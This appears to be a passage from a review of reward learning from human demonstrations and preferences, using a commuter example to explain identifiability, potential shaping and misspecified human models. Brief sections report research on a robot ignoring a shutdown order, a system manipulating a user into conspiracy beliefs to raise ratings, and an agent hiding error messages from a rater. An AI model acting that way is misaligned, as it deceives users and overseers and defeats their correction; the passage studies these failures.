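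Language models can also ask for clarification, but they don't do so reliably. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place pieces that were easy to confuse. When they asked, nearly all their questions named the confusing piece, and fewer than 1 per cent of the responses were generic hedges. But the models' internal uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger a question consistently.

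Asking the commuter to compare another fast ride with a slow one would not help much, because she would probably prefer the slow one again. A better question would describe the conflict: "You drive fast but prefer slow rides. Which should the car follow?" Even then, she might answer "drive like me" while believing that she drives more calmly than she does.

Her answer is therefore also fallible feedback. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that obeys literally. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. If the model lacks a feature she cares about, the robot may do better by obeying. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot with an error in its reward model can ignore an instruction to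 shut down.

The software can discount a sincere correction in the same way. Suppose that after the ten drives and ten answers, when C stands at 90 per cent, the software asks whether she prefers slow or medium, and she says slow. With a β of 1, her answer lowers C only to 83 per cent, and the car keeps driving at medium speed. With a β of 5 for this one answer, B rises to 89 per cent and the car slows down.

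## Whether feedback can identify the intended objective

So far the commuter's feedback has been scarce, noisy or contradictory. Suppose instead that she could provide unlimited drives and answers with one unchanging reward in mind, and that the software knew exactly how she produced them. *Identifiability* is the question of whether feedback of a given kind would then single out one reward function. Usually more than one would still fit, but those that fit often lead to the same behaviour, at least on the roads where she gave the feedback.

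### Potential shaping

Suppose a trip goes from A through B to C. The step from A to B earns a reward of 0 and the step from B to C earns 1, with no discounting, so later rewards count in full. Suppose also that each place has a number called its *potential*, which is 5 for B and 0 for A and C. Each step's reward is then changed by adding the potential of the place where the step ends and subtracting that of the place where it starts.

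| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | +5 − 0 | 5 |
| B to C | 1 | +0 − 5 | −4 |
| Whole trip | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers call this *potential shaping*. B's potential enters the total once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. On any trip, the total changes only by the potential of the last place minus that of the first. All trips from A to C therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. With discounting, the general formula is

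R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a leads from state s to state s′, Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never affects which behaviour is best.

The shaped reward slightly resembles the faulty Atari rewards that gave an agent credit for approaching a key. But here an agent that goes from A to B and back gains 5 and then loses 5, so going in circles earns nothing.

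No comparison of whole trips from A to C can reveal the shaping, but a comparison of single steps can. Suppose people judge a clip by the reward inside it, with a rationality coefficient of 1. Under the original reward, they prefer the step from B to C 73 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward, they prefer it about once in 8,100 answers. (People may judge clips in other ways, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that this affects which rewards their answers can identify.)

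### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave each kind of feedback unchanged. They assume unlimited data, a known environment and a correct model of the human with a known β.

| Unlimited feedback | What it can't determine |
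|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator | Anything that leaves the best actions the same wherever she goes |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping; how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
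| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of clips | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything except the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |

Mistakes in demonstrations are informative, as they are in the Seaquest comparisons. How often a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the back streets shows how much worse they are than the motorway. Skalse and colleagues stress that this benefit depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes, and on having many comparisons of each pair of clips.

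The result for comparisons of clips also requires more variety than most experiments provide. It assumes people can compare clips of any length, even a single step with no step at all, but the Atari annotators compared only 25-step clips. Suppose the commuter loses 1 point for every minute on the road, and she compares only one-minute clips of driving. Adding 2 points to every minute would not change the probability of any of her answers, but the reward would become +1 per minute, and the car would do best by never arriving.

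Rewards learned for language models have a similar ambiguity. When raters compare two answers to the same prompt, any constant added to both rewards cancels, so the comparisons can't determine it. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique once the reward of one reference answer is known. The ambiguity is normally harmless because the model chooses only between answers to the same prompt.

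Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the feedback gives the same result when the system uses it. Every row in the table except the last meets this test when the goal is to find the best behaviour in the environment where people gave the feedback. The last row, error-free comparisons, can fail this test when chance is involved. Suppose a task lasts one step, and the system can take 2 points for certain or a gamble that pays 3 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 1.5 points on average, so the system should decline it. If the learned reward turns the 3 into a 9, every comparison still comes out the same way, but the gamble now appears to be worth 4.5 points, so the system would take it.

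### What a second signal adds

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two *incomparable* kinds of feedback always leaves less ambiguity than either kind alone. Two kinds are incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't.

Suppose the software has four candidate rewards, each combining a destination (the office or the station) with a gap to the car ahead (one second or two). Feedback that reveals only the destination leaves two candidates, and so does feedback that reveals only the gap. Combining the two leaves one. But if both kinds of feedback reveal only the destination, two candidates remain.

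Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback have similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. The table shows this for the two signals designers are most likely to combine. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations leave open everything that Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories leave open, so demonstrations add no information once the software has unlimited comparisons. An exception is a person who compares clips without error but makes occasional mistakes when demonstrating. Her comparisons can detect potential shaping, and her demonstrations show the sizes of rewards that her comparisons only rank.

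The main reason to combine demonstrations and preferences is therefore that feedback is limited. Limited feedback produced both the advantage that Larian and colleagues found for demonstrations and the complementary gaps in *MAVRL*'s maps.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to act when feedback leaves the reward ambiguous. They treat each piece of feedback as the set of rewards that fit it, and keep only the rewards that appear in every set. They then choose the action whose worst possible loss under the remaining rewards is smallest, whereas most existing methods pick one of those rewards arbitrarily.

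Suppose the feedback leaves two possible rewards for the commuter's three routes. One gives the motorway 10, the main road 7 and the back streets 0, and the other gives them 0, 7 and 10. Choosing the best route under an arbitrarily picked reward could lose 10 points, while choosing the main road loses at most 3. That 3-point maximum loss measures how inadequate the feedback is for the decision, and a designer can use it to judge whether to collect more. If the system had to output a reward instead of a route, this approach could return the average of the two, 5, 7 and 5, even though that average doesn't fit the feedback.

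The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in every set. Suppose the software treats the commuter's one-second gap as the best possible driving, and her preference for two seconds as free of error. Only rewards that score the two gaps equally fit both. Combining the feedback has made the set smaller, but it has excluded any reward that favors the one-second gap she wants as a driver or the two-second gap she wants as a passenger.

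### Why it matters on new roads

Ambiguity that remains after feedback may be harmless in one environment but change what the system does in another. Suppose the commuter approaches a yellow light that she clears half the time if she accelerates. Stopping is worth 0 points. Under the first of two possible rewards, accelerating is worth 1 point whether or not she clears the light, and under the second it is worth 11 if she clears it and −9 if she doesn't. Accelerating is worth 1 on average under both, so her driving doesn't show which reward is hers. In a town where she would clear the light only 10 per cent of the time, accelerating is still worth 1 under the first reward, so the car should accelerate, but it averages −7 under the second, so the car should stop.

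Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. For any values assigned to the actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward gives those actions exactly those values and still fits the original demonstrations perfectly. Comparisons of recorded rides can help because the recordings show whether the car cleared the light. The theorem also relies on the reward being able to depend on an action's outcome, which a designer can prevent by making the reward depend only on the state and the action.

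Potential shaping can still cause problems when the environment changes. In the trip from A to C, the shaped reward gives 5 points for reaching B and subtracts 4 on the next step. If the road beyond B closes and trips end at B, the shaped reward gives 5 points to a trip whose true value is 0. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of behavioural data alone can resolve this ambiguity when the reward depends on both states and actions. If the reward depends only on the state, it can be identified up to a constant in some environments.

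Feedback also can't show how a person weighs two features against each other if the two always change together in the environment. Suppose that in the commuter's home town, every extra minute on a route comes with one extra hard stop. The difference in reward between any two routes is then the same whether the reward is −1 per minute and −5 per stop or −3 for each, so no drive or answer in that town can distinguish the two rewards. Elsewhere, a route might save three minutes but add one hard stop. That change lowers the total by 2 points under the first reward and raises it by 6 under the second.

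Larian and colleagues' theorem about single environments describes this situation. When they tested their method for choosing environments on 50 grid layouts, a teacher who knew the true reward needed only four to seven layouts on average, depending on the type of feedback. The learned reward then led to the best behaviour on ten layouts the teacher hadn't used. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would find it harder to choose the right layouts.

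The system may not need to identify the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently different training environments guarantee good behaviour in a new one even when some ambiguity remains. "Sufficiently different" means that the environments' tables of probabilities for where each action leads are linearly independent.

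### When the human model is unknown too

All these results assume that the software knows how the commuter's behaviour depends on her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if it has to infer this as well. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The software observes only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. If the commuter always takes the motorway, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

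| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever scores highest | R, which is highest for the motorway |
| Anti-rational: does whatever scores lowest | −R, which is lowest for the motorway |
| Indifferent: takes the motorway whatever the reward | Zero for everything |

Every possible reward fits the person's behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward altogether. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, since each explanation can be extended to match whatever she does there. Without further assumptions, any policy the car adopts could incur at least half of the largest possible loss.

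Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra symbols, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The indifferent planner is simpler still, because its program only has to describe what the person does, which any correct explanation must also do.

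A sensible explanation also has to include which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are, which takes a lot of information. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument that the sensible explanation must be more complicated is informal, and they call it a conjecture, but the problem with the reversed sign doesn't depend on it.

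The same ambiguity can arise when both explanations are more plausible than an anti-rational commuter. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the winning pair. Her objectives in the two cases are exact opposites, but she pursues each rationally and makes the same move.

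### Answers are behaviour too

The software could instead show the commuter two rides and ask which she prefers, rather than guessing from how she drives. If it assumes that she usually picks the ride she likes more, a few answers are enough to rule out −R. It could then use her answers as a guide to what she was trying to do, and look for mistakes in her driving.

But the result depends entirely on that assumption. Answering a question is also behaviour, and it has its own planner. Someone who always names the ride she likes less, and drives the way she likes least, gives the same answers and demonstrations as someone with the opposite preferences who names the ride she likes more and drives the way she likes most. In the formulas for both signals, the reward R appears only in the product β × R, which stays the same if β and R both change sign. Multiplying the two probabilities together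 therefore leaves R and −R equally likely, however much feedback there is. Most software avoids this ambiguity because its designers require β to be positive.

Asking Alice whether she wanted to win would not settle the poker case either. If she is flattering Bob and he is listening, she will say yes.

Preferences still have an advantage over demonstrations, because it is easier to believe that people can usually pick the better of two rides than that they drive as they intend. A designer who assumes that people can usually pick the better ride can learn the planner behind their driving from data.

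Anti-rational people are easy to rule out, but a positive β for both signals doesn't explain why the commuter drives fast and prefers slow rides. Either habit or a change of role would explain it. Each explanation pairs a believable planner with a different reward, and more drives and answers of the same kind would fit both.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for an ordinary bias. They model a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from whether each choice succeeds, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose one option succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the system can't tell the two users apart, however many choices it observes.

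The system may learn more by intervening. It can make an option fail several times in a row and see whether the user gives it up. An unbiased user will give it up, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures more the more she already believes in the option, will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes these two kinds of user almost perfectly, provided the user was confident in the option at the start. The test can fail to detect a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. For example, a user who sees every failure correctly but misses half the successes will see a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. Choosing a test therefore requires an assumption about the kind of bias, and running this one means deliberately giving people bad results.

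### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want isn't hopeless, but that it needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply. People evidently have such beliefs. For example, a passenger who sees a driver miss an exit and swear assumes that the driver didn't want to miss it. Because people often agree in these judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

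A designer could try to build those shared assumptions into the software, including what people know about each other's biases. But people only partly agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies showing that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. So the software would have to be based on somebody's view of which of the commuter's actions are mistakes.

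In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more specific assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people make good use of limited time and attention. The commuter's habitual detour would then be a way to avoid planning a new route every morning, and a choice she had thought about for longer would be stronger evidence of what she wants. An anti-rational planner would be very unlikely under this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely hard to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as efficient for our ancestors assumes that people's goals match what evolution optimizes for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version doesn't need that assumption, but applying it still requires specifying how much effort each kind of thinking takes.

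Another approach is to learn the planner from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on tasks where the reward is known to learn how behaviour relates to reward, then applies it to tasks where the reward is unknown. If people always brake late on the training tasks, the model can learn to discount late braking. This still requires assumptions, but they are easier to defend than assuming a particular planner. Someone has to specify what people wanted on the training tasks, and people's habits on those tasks have to resemble their habits elsewhere.

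### Preferences that change or don't exist yet

A deeper objection is that there may be no fixed reward to identify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people don't have a complete ranking of outcomes. On their account, people facing a choice judge the options by different values, weigh those values against each other if they can, and then decide, and a preference is the result of this process. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related point, that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences but not whatever in their minds produced them.

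The commuter might weigh two rides and be unable to say whether she prefers the one that gets her to a job interview on time or the one that gives cyclists more room. If she found them equally good, making the first ride a minute faster would settle it, but she may still be unable to say. The Bradley–Terry rule can't represent this. If she answers at random, it gives the rides equal rewards and predicts that saving a minute will make her favor the first.

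Preferences also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods with detailed models of human error mostly assume that people's behaviour follows a fixed rule. A commuter in her first week with an automated car is still finding out what she likes. If some of her caution comes from distrust, she may later want a faster ride than she asks for now. More feedback wouldn't show whether the car should follow her current preferences or her later ones.

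The intended objective is even harder to identify from feedback when the system can influence how the person's preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he would rate being shown them at −100 points, but once the system has made him a believer, he rates it at +100 each time. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps. A system that always uses his initial ratings won't convert him, but if he starts as a believer, it will keep him one.

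Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should do when people's preferences change. Each one either encouraged the system to influence people in ways they might not want or made it so cautious that it often did nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system fitted to people's preferences at one moment may work against their longer-term commitments.

The best reply starts from a point that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede: a reward function can work well for a narrow task, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade time against comfort. How hard a car should brake on the way to work involves the same trade-off. The commuter may never have thought about it, but she would probably give much the same answer each time she did, and a method could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This won't help if her values change,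 because neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target for general-purpose assistants, which is to meet the standards of a good assistant. These standards include respecting what the user wants and leaving some choices to her. They argue that much existing training already works this way, because raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions, not how much they personally would like to receive it. On that view, the Atari contractors who marked down a character's death were applying a standard of good play.

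This changes what the feedback is about, and it may be easier for people to agree on what makes a good chauffeur than for the commuter to rank every possible ride. But a system would still have to learn the standard from what people do and say. A chauffeur who always brakes early might be following the standard, or he may just be used to an old car, and his demonstrations would look the same either way.

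## How errors in the model of the human change the learned reward

Software that learns from the commuter has to assume a model of how she drives, and every such model is at least slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slight error in the model can make the learned reward badly wrong, but it also identifies conditions under which this can't happen. Learning from people is workable only when a slight error can't have such a large effect.

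### How far a small error can spread

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Their negative result covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model's predictions by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward is so far from the learned one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

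Such a person has to be very odd. In a version of their example, someone who wants either high or low settings turns a dial between 0 and 1. The software sees her choose exactly 1, so it infers that she wants high settings. But suppose people who want low settings are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in the top trillionth of the dial. This affects fewer than one in a thousand of their choices, so the model is almost right about them. Yet a setting of exactly 1 is overwhelming evidence that she wants low settings. The example also requires the software to see only that one rare choice, and Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

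Their positive result assumes that a single reward fits the demonstrations best, which sets aside the ambiguities in the previous section. It also assumes *strong log-concavity*: as a weight in the reward changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least some number c. An action that becomes less likely as a weight grows therefore can't become more likely again as the weight grows further. Under these conditions, averaged over the demonstrations the software might see,

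squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence in the situations the person meets.

Suppose the commuter values one ride 1 point above another, and the software is given only the range of possible gaps, −1 to 1. The Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1 predicts that she picks the better ride 73 per cent of the time, but she picks it only 65 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.016 and c is 0.20, so the learned gap can be wrong by at most 0.40. With unlimited answers, the software would learn a gap of 0.62, which is wrong by 0.38. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the limit on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

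Hong and colleagues require both the person's behaviour and the model of it to be log-concave. With unlimited data, only the model needs to be. The true reward then fits the person's behaviour worse than a perfect description would, by exactly the divergence between that behaviour and the model's predictions, and the learned reward fits at least as well as the true one. Log-concavity limits how far apart two rewards with such similar fits can be. Dropping the requirement on the person makes the result more useful, because a designer can check whether the model is log-concave but not whether the person's behaviour is. Some natural models are not log-concave. In one small grid, for example, moving up is the best action when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

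The bound can also be too loose to use. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues use the gap between her discount factor and the one the model assumes to calculate a ceiling on the divergence. In their grid experiment, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the ceiling is 1,200 for a person whose discount factor is 0.90. The reward they were estimating lay between 1 and 4, so its squared error could not exceed 9 even without the bound.

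Their test with human data was more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, and the team trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Software then inferred the landing pad's position from the network's play. It started with a model of a near-perfect player, and the team gradually mixed the network itself into that model. The error in the inferred position fell as the model became more accurate. But the pad's position was the only unknown, and the team improved the model by mixing in the true one, which a designer who doesn't have the true model can't do.

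### A driver who looks only a few minutes ahead

Real biases can be large. Suppose the commuter reaches a junction where she can take a side street where traffic is moving or wait to join the motorway. The side street is worth 1 point to her and the motorway 3, but the motorway's benefit comes only later. She looks just a few minutes ahead, so she compares 1 with 0, and with β = 1 she takes the side street 73 per cent of the time.

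The software compares two candidate rewards, one in which the motorway is worth 3 and one in which it is worth 0. She would behave the same way under both, so a correct model of her would leave the probability of each at 50 per cent. A Boltzmann model assumes that she weighs up the whole of each route, so it predicts that she would take the side street only 12 per cent of the time if the motorway were worth 3. Under this model, after she has taken the side street on seven mornings and the motorway on three, the odds are about 9,300 to 1 against the true reward, in which the motorway is worth 3.

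In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same kind of failure in simulation. They gave simulated people various biases and placed them in small random environments with 64 candidate rewards. When the software treated these people as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour.

In many cases, assuming the right type of bias was enough to avoid this, even with the wrong strength. For example, some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and a model that gradually discounts the future still did better on them than the Boltzmann model.

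If the software has an exact model of the person, a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their reward than a rational person's. In a driving task, Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible rewards that valued speed differently. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the software learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The behaviour of these three-step drivers gave the software about half the information it needed to identify the reward. The benefit depends on knowing how far ahead the person plans, and no real people took part.

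### Setting β separately

A designer who doesn't know the bias can at least measure β for each kind of feedback by having people give that feedback for a known objective, as Ghosal and colleagues propose. In their simulations of very unreliable people, fitting β to five responses for each of four known rewards led to much better learned rewards than setting it to the usual 1, and the results were nearly the same as with the true β.

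Suppose the designer tells the short-sighted commuter that the motorway is worth 3 points, and she still takes the side street 73 per cent of the time. The best-fitting non-negative β is then zero, so the software would ignore her route choices and keep both candidates at 50 per cent. But if the designer measures β on a short trip where all the rewards come immediately, she will look reliable, and the software will reach the same wrong conclusion as before.

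Setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of her choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. If she picks an option 2 points below the best, that probability is at most 14 per cent with a β of 1 and 0.005 per cent with a β of 5. If she makes no mistakes, a β that is too low mainly slows the software's learning.

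Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when setting β. This is sensible for a single signal, but when two signals conflict, lowering the β of one gives the other more influence on the learned reward. This happened with the commuter who drove fast but expressed a preference for driving slowly. They also warn against always starting with demonstrations, as the robot arm and Atari methods do, because comparisons can be more informative when people are unreliable.

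### A demonstrator who is teaching

The commuter may also drive differently because she knows the car is learning. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person *literal* if she simply pursues her objective and *pedagogic* if she chooses demonstrations that teach that objective.

In their example, people may walk on the pavement, and a robot has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses each half the time, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is allowed, then sees someone use the pavement. The probability falls to 33 per cent if the robot assumes that she is literal, and to zero if it assumes that she is teaching. If she is actually literal, the second assumption may lead the robot to rule out the grass wrongly.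 The opposite mistake, reading a teacher literally, only makes the robot's conclusion too weak.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. A robot that assumes the person is literal does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher adapts to it. With a literal person, it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because its model of the person is correct.

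The proof assumes that the teaching helps a robot that takes it literally, but exaggerated teaching may not. If the commuter wants a two-second gap but leaves four seconds for emphasis, software that takes her literally will learn that she wants four seconds.

Milli and Dragan also used data from sixty people who had moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each colour either safe or penalised. Half of them knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. These teachers often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles. Even so, software that expected teaching inferred the rewards from their routes slightly less accurately than software that didn't, although the difference wasn't significant.

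The software that expected teaching did poorly partly because not everyone teaches. In the teaching group, the teaching model described only 70 per cent of people better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture lowered the software's accuracy to 90 per cent, so the mixture explains only part of the poor result.

A model that predicts a person's behaviour better can be worse at inferring their objective. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two objectives, three behaviours and nine observations. The better predictor gives the true objectives a combined probability of 12.5 per cent, and the worse predictor gives them 14.8 per cent. The worse predictor badly underestimates how often one behaviour occurs, but this does no harm because only one objective ever produces that behaviour. It does better on the only ambiguous behaviour, which both objectives produce. The positive theorem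 of Hong and colleagues is consistent with this result. It shows only that a better model lowers the upper bound on the reward error, and the error itself can rise while staying below that bound. Hong and colleagues describe the theorem more strongly, as showing that better models steadily improve the reward.

### Options the person never considered

Software can also infer the wrong reward from a demonstration because its model of the person's options is wrong, as with the commuter who had never heard of the bypass. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies how much harm such errors do. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she noticed only the flashy packet, and a robot infers that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

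The commuter knows two routes, the main road at 30 minutes and the back streets at 40, and she takes the main road. Suppose the software considers two candidate reward functions, one in which she gains 0.1 points for each extra minute and one in which she loses 0.1. It starts with equal probabilities for both and uses a β of 1. Its conclusion depends on which routes it assumes she considered.

| Routes the software assumes she considered | Probability that she prefers shorter trips |
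|---|---|
| Main road (30 minutes), back streets (40) | 73% |
| Those two, a bypass (20) and a tunnel (15) | 33% |
| Main road, bypass and tunnel | 16% |

In the last row, the main road is the slowest route on the software's list, so someone who chooses it appears to want long trips.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated people in four grids. Most errors in the list of options made no difference to what the robot did. The worst results came when only the robot's list had the best option and the person's list had another option that the robot's lacked, as in the last row. The robot then lost 2.06 points on average and 24.7 in the worst case. When only the robot's list had the best option but it also had everything on the person's list, the average loss was 0.23 points. When both lists had the best option and the robot's list was longer, the error helped very slightly.

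They therefore suggest that designers assume a long list. That would avoid the case in the last row of the table, but the commuter could still be an example of the case in the second row. Showing her a ride on the bypass and a ride on the main road works better, because the software then has the two options she is choosing between.

### What a person judges when she compares clips

For preferences, the Bradley–Terry rule assumes that people compare the total reward inside each clip, known as the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Their measure is *regret*, which for tasks without chance is

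value at the start − (reward in the clip + value at the end),

where value means the total future reward under the best possible behaviour. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero.

Suppose the commuter loses 1 point for each minute on the road and starts ten minutes from the office. One clip shows her driving towards the office for two minutes, and another shows her driving away from it for two minutes. She loses 2 points in both, so the partial-return model predicts that she is equally likely to prefer either clip. The first clip ends eight minutes from the office and has a regret of 0. The second ends twelve minutes away and has a regret of 4, so with a β of 1 the regret model predicts that she will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

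Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from fifty of them. The regret model assigned their answers a geometric average probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing. The advantage is small, and neither model predicts people well. Both models learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving when given large sets of preferences, but the regret model did so more often with small sets.

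*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines cases where people judge decisions but the software treats their answers as judgements of partial return. The software could fit the commuter's answers by giving 0 points for each minute towards the office and −2 for each minute away. A car that maximises this reward will still drive to the office. But the numbers reflect which decisions are good on today's roads, not what she wants. If a bridge closes and the best route now begins by heading away from the office, the learned reward still penalises every minute of that stretch.

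### Changing the answers to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to follow whichever preference model the software assumes. They taught all participants the reward in a similar game, then tried several ways to influence how participants compared clips.

| Method | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
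|---|---|---|---|
| Show the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first method needs the true reward, so it works only as a proof of concept. The last method, changing the question, is the easiest to use. Asking either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" led to better learned rewards than asking "Which path do you prefer?"

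The learned reward wasn't always better when people's answers followed the model more closely. After people had trained to judge partial return, the rewards learned from their answers did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return leaving the reward ambiguous. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question intended to produce one kind of judgement significantly shifted people towards another. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the statistical tests compared individual answers, which came from only nine or ten people per group in most of the experiments.

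Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people to judge both the outcome and the decision, because the two judgments can differ. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, even if buying the ticket was a mistake. Similarly, if the commuter watches a car run a yellow light and make it through, she could say that the ride went well but the decision was bad. If her answers were labeled by question, the software could learn both how she values the outcome and how much risk she accepts.

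### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful rater can still misjudge an AI's behavior if she sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads its log. The agent can hide its error messages, so a log without errors may come from either a successful installation or a failed one. The paper represents the rater's guess about what happened as a probability for each sequence of events that could have produced the log.

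Suppose a success is worth 10 points, a failure is worth −5, and the rater thinks that 20 per cent of clean logs hide a failure. She then values every clean log at 7. An agent that fails can raise its score from −5 to 7 by hiding the errors, and hiding them raises the score unless she is certain that a clean log means failure. Software that assumes she saw everything will learn a reward that favours hiding errors. If its model of her included the 20 per cent estimate, it could treat her answer as a judgement of a mixture of successes and failures.

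More comparisons of the same logs won't correct this, just as more footage from the same camera wouldn't have shown that the simulated gripper was only hovering in front of its object. A demonstration might correct it, because an engineer installing the software has little reason to hide the errors from herself.

### Learning the bias from data

Software might be able to learn a person's bias when designers can't guess it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator in random grids. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations or made detours to avoid them. Half of the twelve also chose their moves with some randomness.

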